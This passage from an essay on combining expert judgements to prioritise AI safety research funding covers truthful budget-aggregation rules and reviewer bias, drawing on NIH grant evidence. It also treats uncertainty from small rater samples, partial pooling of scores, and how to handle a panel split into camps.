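(All four rules would give each area a third in the earlier example with medians of 20, because the three answers there are symmetrical.)

The least-distance rule also belongs to the phantom family, with phantoms that rise one at a time. Freeman and colleagues proved that under any rule in the family, no expert acting alone can bring the result closer to her preferred split by misreporting it. If the phantoms stay fixed, a false answer can only push medians away from that split. The phantoms then move to restore the total to 100, which may bring the result closer to her split, but never by more than the false answer pushed it away.

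The two phantom rules treat minorities differently. If 100 experts want to give everything to one area and 99 want to give everything to another, the least-distance rule gives the first area the whole budget, while the independent-markets rule splits it almost equally. But the independent-markets rule can change a share that all the experts agree on. If two experts answer (80, 20, 0) and (80, 0, 20), it returns (60, 20, 20), although both would prefer (80, 10, 10). Freeman and colleagues showed that no phantom rule can always avoid such results and also give groups that want everything to go to one area shares in proportion to their size. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) notes that truthful rules also exist outside the phantom family.

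A foundation whose advisers fall into several camps should probably prefer independent markets, because the least-distance rule could leave a large minority with nothing. But these rules only encourage experts to be honest about what they want, so an expert who wants all the money for her own field can honestly answer 100.

### Experts who judge their own fields

When only a few experts answer, one biased expert can greatly change the result. An area with four raters and an average of 4 on both questions has a promise score of 16, which would put it 19th in the O'Brien survey. If one of those raters changed both answers from "neutral" to "strongly agree", the score would rise to 20.25 and the area would come second. In a budget split with ten experts, one who gives her own area 100 points instead of 20 raises its mean by 8 points, or $2.4 million of a $30 million budget.

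Even in an anonymous survey like O'Brien's, asking each expert for her field would make it possible to check for this bias, although in a very small field the answer may identify her.

The best evidence on the size of the bias comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a draft based on almost 100,000 applications, counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so related reviewers might favour an applicant on merit. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who had more influence. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as an improvement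 of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality.

Related reviewers were also better at recognising good work. In the draft, Li estimated that treating related applicants as unrelated would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%, measured by later publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Bias could do more harm in an AI safety survey, because many areas in the O'Brien survey had three or four raters, while NIH committees have 15 to 30 permanent members.

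Experts don't always favour their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on work closer to their own. Experts can also help themselves by marking down rivals. *Community review* describes grant rounds in which 65% of reviewers had applied with competing projects. These reviewers gave significantly lower scores than the others.

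Favouritism can also come from ties other than a shared field. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, studied 37,073 applications to the European Research Council and found that reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their citizenship or country of work. An AI safety survey should therefore ask experts about their employers and funders as well as their fields.

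An analyst who knows each expert's field can leave out experts' ratings of their own fields. This removes the direct conflict of interest but also some of the best-informed answers, and an expert can still rate every rival field 1. Leaving out own-field answers works better with budget splits. If an expert gives her own field 60 points and two others 30 and 10, the analyst can keep just the 3-to-1 ratio between the other two. Her points for her own field don't affect that ratio, so she gains little by distorting it.

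As a compromise, the analyst could count own-field answers at half weight, or subtract the average gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings. Subtracting the gap treats all of it as bias, although insiders may know something that outsiders don't. Li could separate bias from knowledge because she had a measure of each application's quality, including those that the NIH rejected. An AI safety funder could do something similar only after several years of recording which projects succeeded. Until then, it should publish the ranking with and without own-field answers, and look more closely at any area whose rank changes a lot between the two.

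### How little four answers show

The O'Brien survey collected 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 for each of the 105 sub-areas, but they were spread very unevenly. Of the 76 ranked areas, 29 had only three or four importance ratings, including eight of the top fifteen.

Research on managing conflicts between different values came tenth. Four people gave it averages of 4.5 for importance and 4.0 for tractability, for a promise score of 18. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. Each average then has a standard error of 0.8/√4 = 0.4. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the standard error of the promise score is about:

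√((4.0 × 0.4)² + (4.5 × 0.4)²) ≈ 2.4

An interval of two standard errors either side runs from 13.2 to 22.8, which covers first place to about 43rd on the published list. The assumed standard deviation isn't especially large. It implies a variance of 0.64, and the combined variances that O'Brien and colleagues published range from 0.29 to 2.80.

The research area of detecting hidden capabilities had 16 raters and a variance of 0.29. The same calculation with its published variances gives an interval from about 17.0 to 20.2, which corresponds to ranks from roughly 2nd to 16th. So many scores are close together that even a well-measured area has an uncertain rank.

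Yoshida and colleagues measured this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random groups from the 91 newborn health experts, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and comparing each group's top 20 ideas with the full panel's. Groups of 15 typically matched 12 of the 20, and groups of 55 matched 15. Once groups reached 45 people, their rankings of all 205 ideas had a correlation of 0.95 with the full panel's, so two rankings can be very similar overall and still produce noticeably different shortlists.

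*Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* used the same method with 42 experts and cites evidence that opinions converge with 40 or more. No area in the O'Brien survey had even half that many raters. The pandemic paper also reports a 95% interval for each score, and AI safety surveys should do the same.

*Partial pooling* makes better use of small samples by moving each area's average towards the average for all areas, and moving it further when there are fewer raters:

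adjusted average = w × area's average + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of raters, and k is the variance among experts rating the same area divided by the variance among the areas' true averages. If the standard deviations are 0.8 among experts and 0.5 among areas, k is 0.64/0.25, or about 2.6. An area with three raters then keeps 54% of its distance from the overall average, and one with sixteen keeps 86%. The 76 ranked areas average 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability. Three people gave forecasting new abilities a perfect 5 for importance, which becomes 3.82 + 0.54 × 1.18 = 4.46. The table shows the effect on some of the promise scores.

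| Area | Raters (importance, tractability) | Published promise | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 9, 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 18.2 (1st) |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16, 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 17.8 (2nd) |
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 3, 4 | 21.25 (1st) | 17.7 (3rd) |
| Tests for deception and persuasion | 4, 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 17.4 (4th) |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3, 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 17.0 (6th) |

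The differences are still too small to justify treating second place as better than third, but the adjustment stops a few enthusiastic answers from putting an area first. It could also give the 29 unranked areas provisional scores, which would be close to the average because so few people rated them. However, an excellent area with few raters also moves towards the average, so a funder should seek more opinions before turning it down.

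Statisticians usually combine experts' answers with a *hierarchical model*, which can also estimate differences among raters. *Research Funding*, an article that argues for a modified lottery, cites a hierarchical model of 18,959 NIH proposals and 14,041 reviewers. The model estimated that reviewer bias affected about a quarter of funding decisions.

### When the average hides two camps

Twelve experts were divided over the importance of research on building verifiable AI systems, whose designs allow mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. Their average rating was 3.92, which alone would suggest mild agreement, but the variance was 2.63. Only two sets of answers fit both figures, and in both, at least seven experts strongly agreed that the area was important, at least three disagreed or strongly disagreed, and nobody was neutral. A funder needs to know about this division, because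 another dozen ratings might move the average slightly without resolving the disagreement.

Before describing a panel as divided, analysts should check that the difference between groups isn't due to chance. In the newborn health survey, the 61 researchers and the 30 other experts shared only ten of their top 20 ideas. But randomly formed groups of those sizes would also disagree about some of the 20. Analysts can split the panel randomly into groups of 61 and 30 many times and count how often the groups' top 20 lists share ten ideas or fewer.

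If the groups have different expectations about AI progress, as they did in the February 2026 summit survey, the funder should see each group's answers separately. Suppose experts who expect very capable AI soon would give 80 points to monitoring and 20 to theory, and those who expect it later would do the reverse. An equal average gives each area 50. A funder who thinks there is a 70% chance that the first group is right should give monitoring more:

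0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

This weighted average is the best split if returns are logarithmic, the funder is dividing the whole budget, and the stakes are the same in both cases. If the stakes are twice as high when AI arrives soon, the first group's weight rises from 70% to 82%, and monitoring should get about 69 points. The survey has to ask about the stakes separately because the experts' splits don't show them.

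The average can be a bad plan if the areas have funding thresholds. If each of two programmes needs $60 million to achieve anything and the budget is $100 million, giving each $50 million wastes all of it. Either group's own split would have paid for one working programme.
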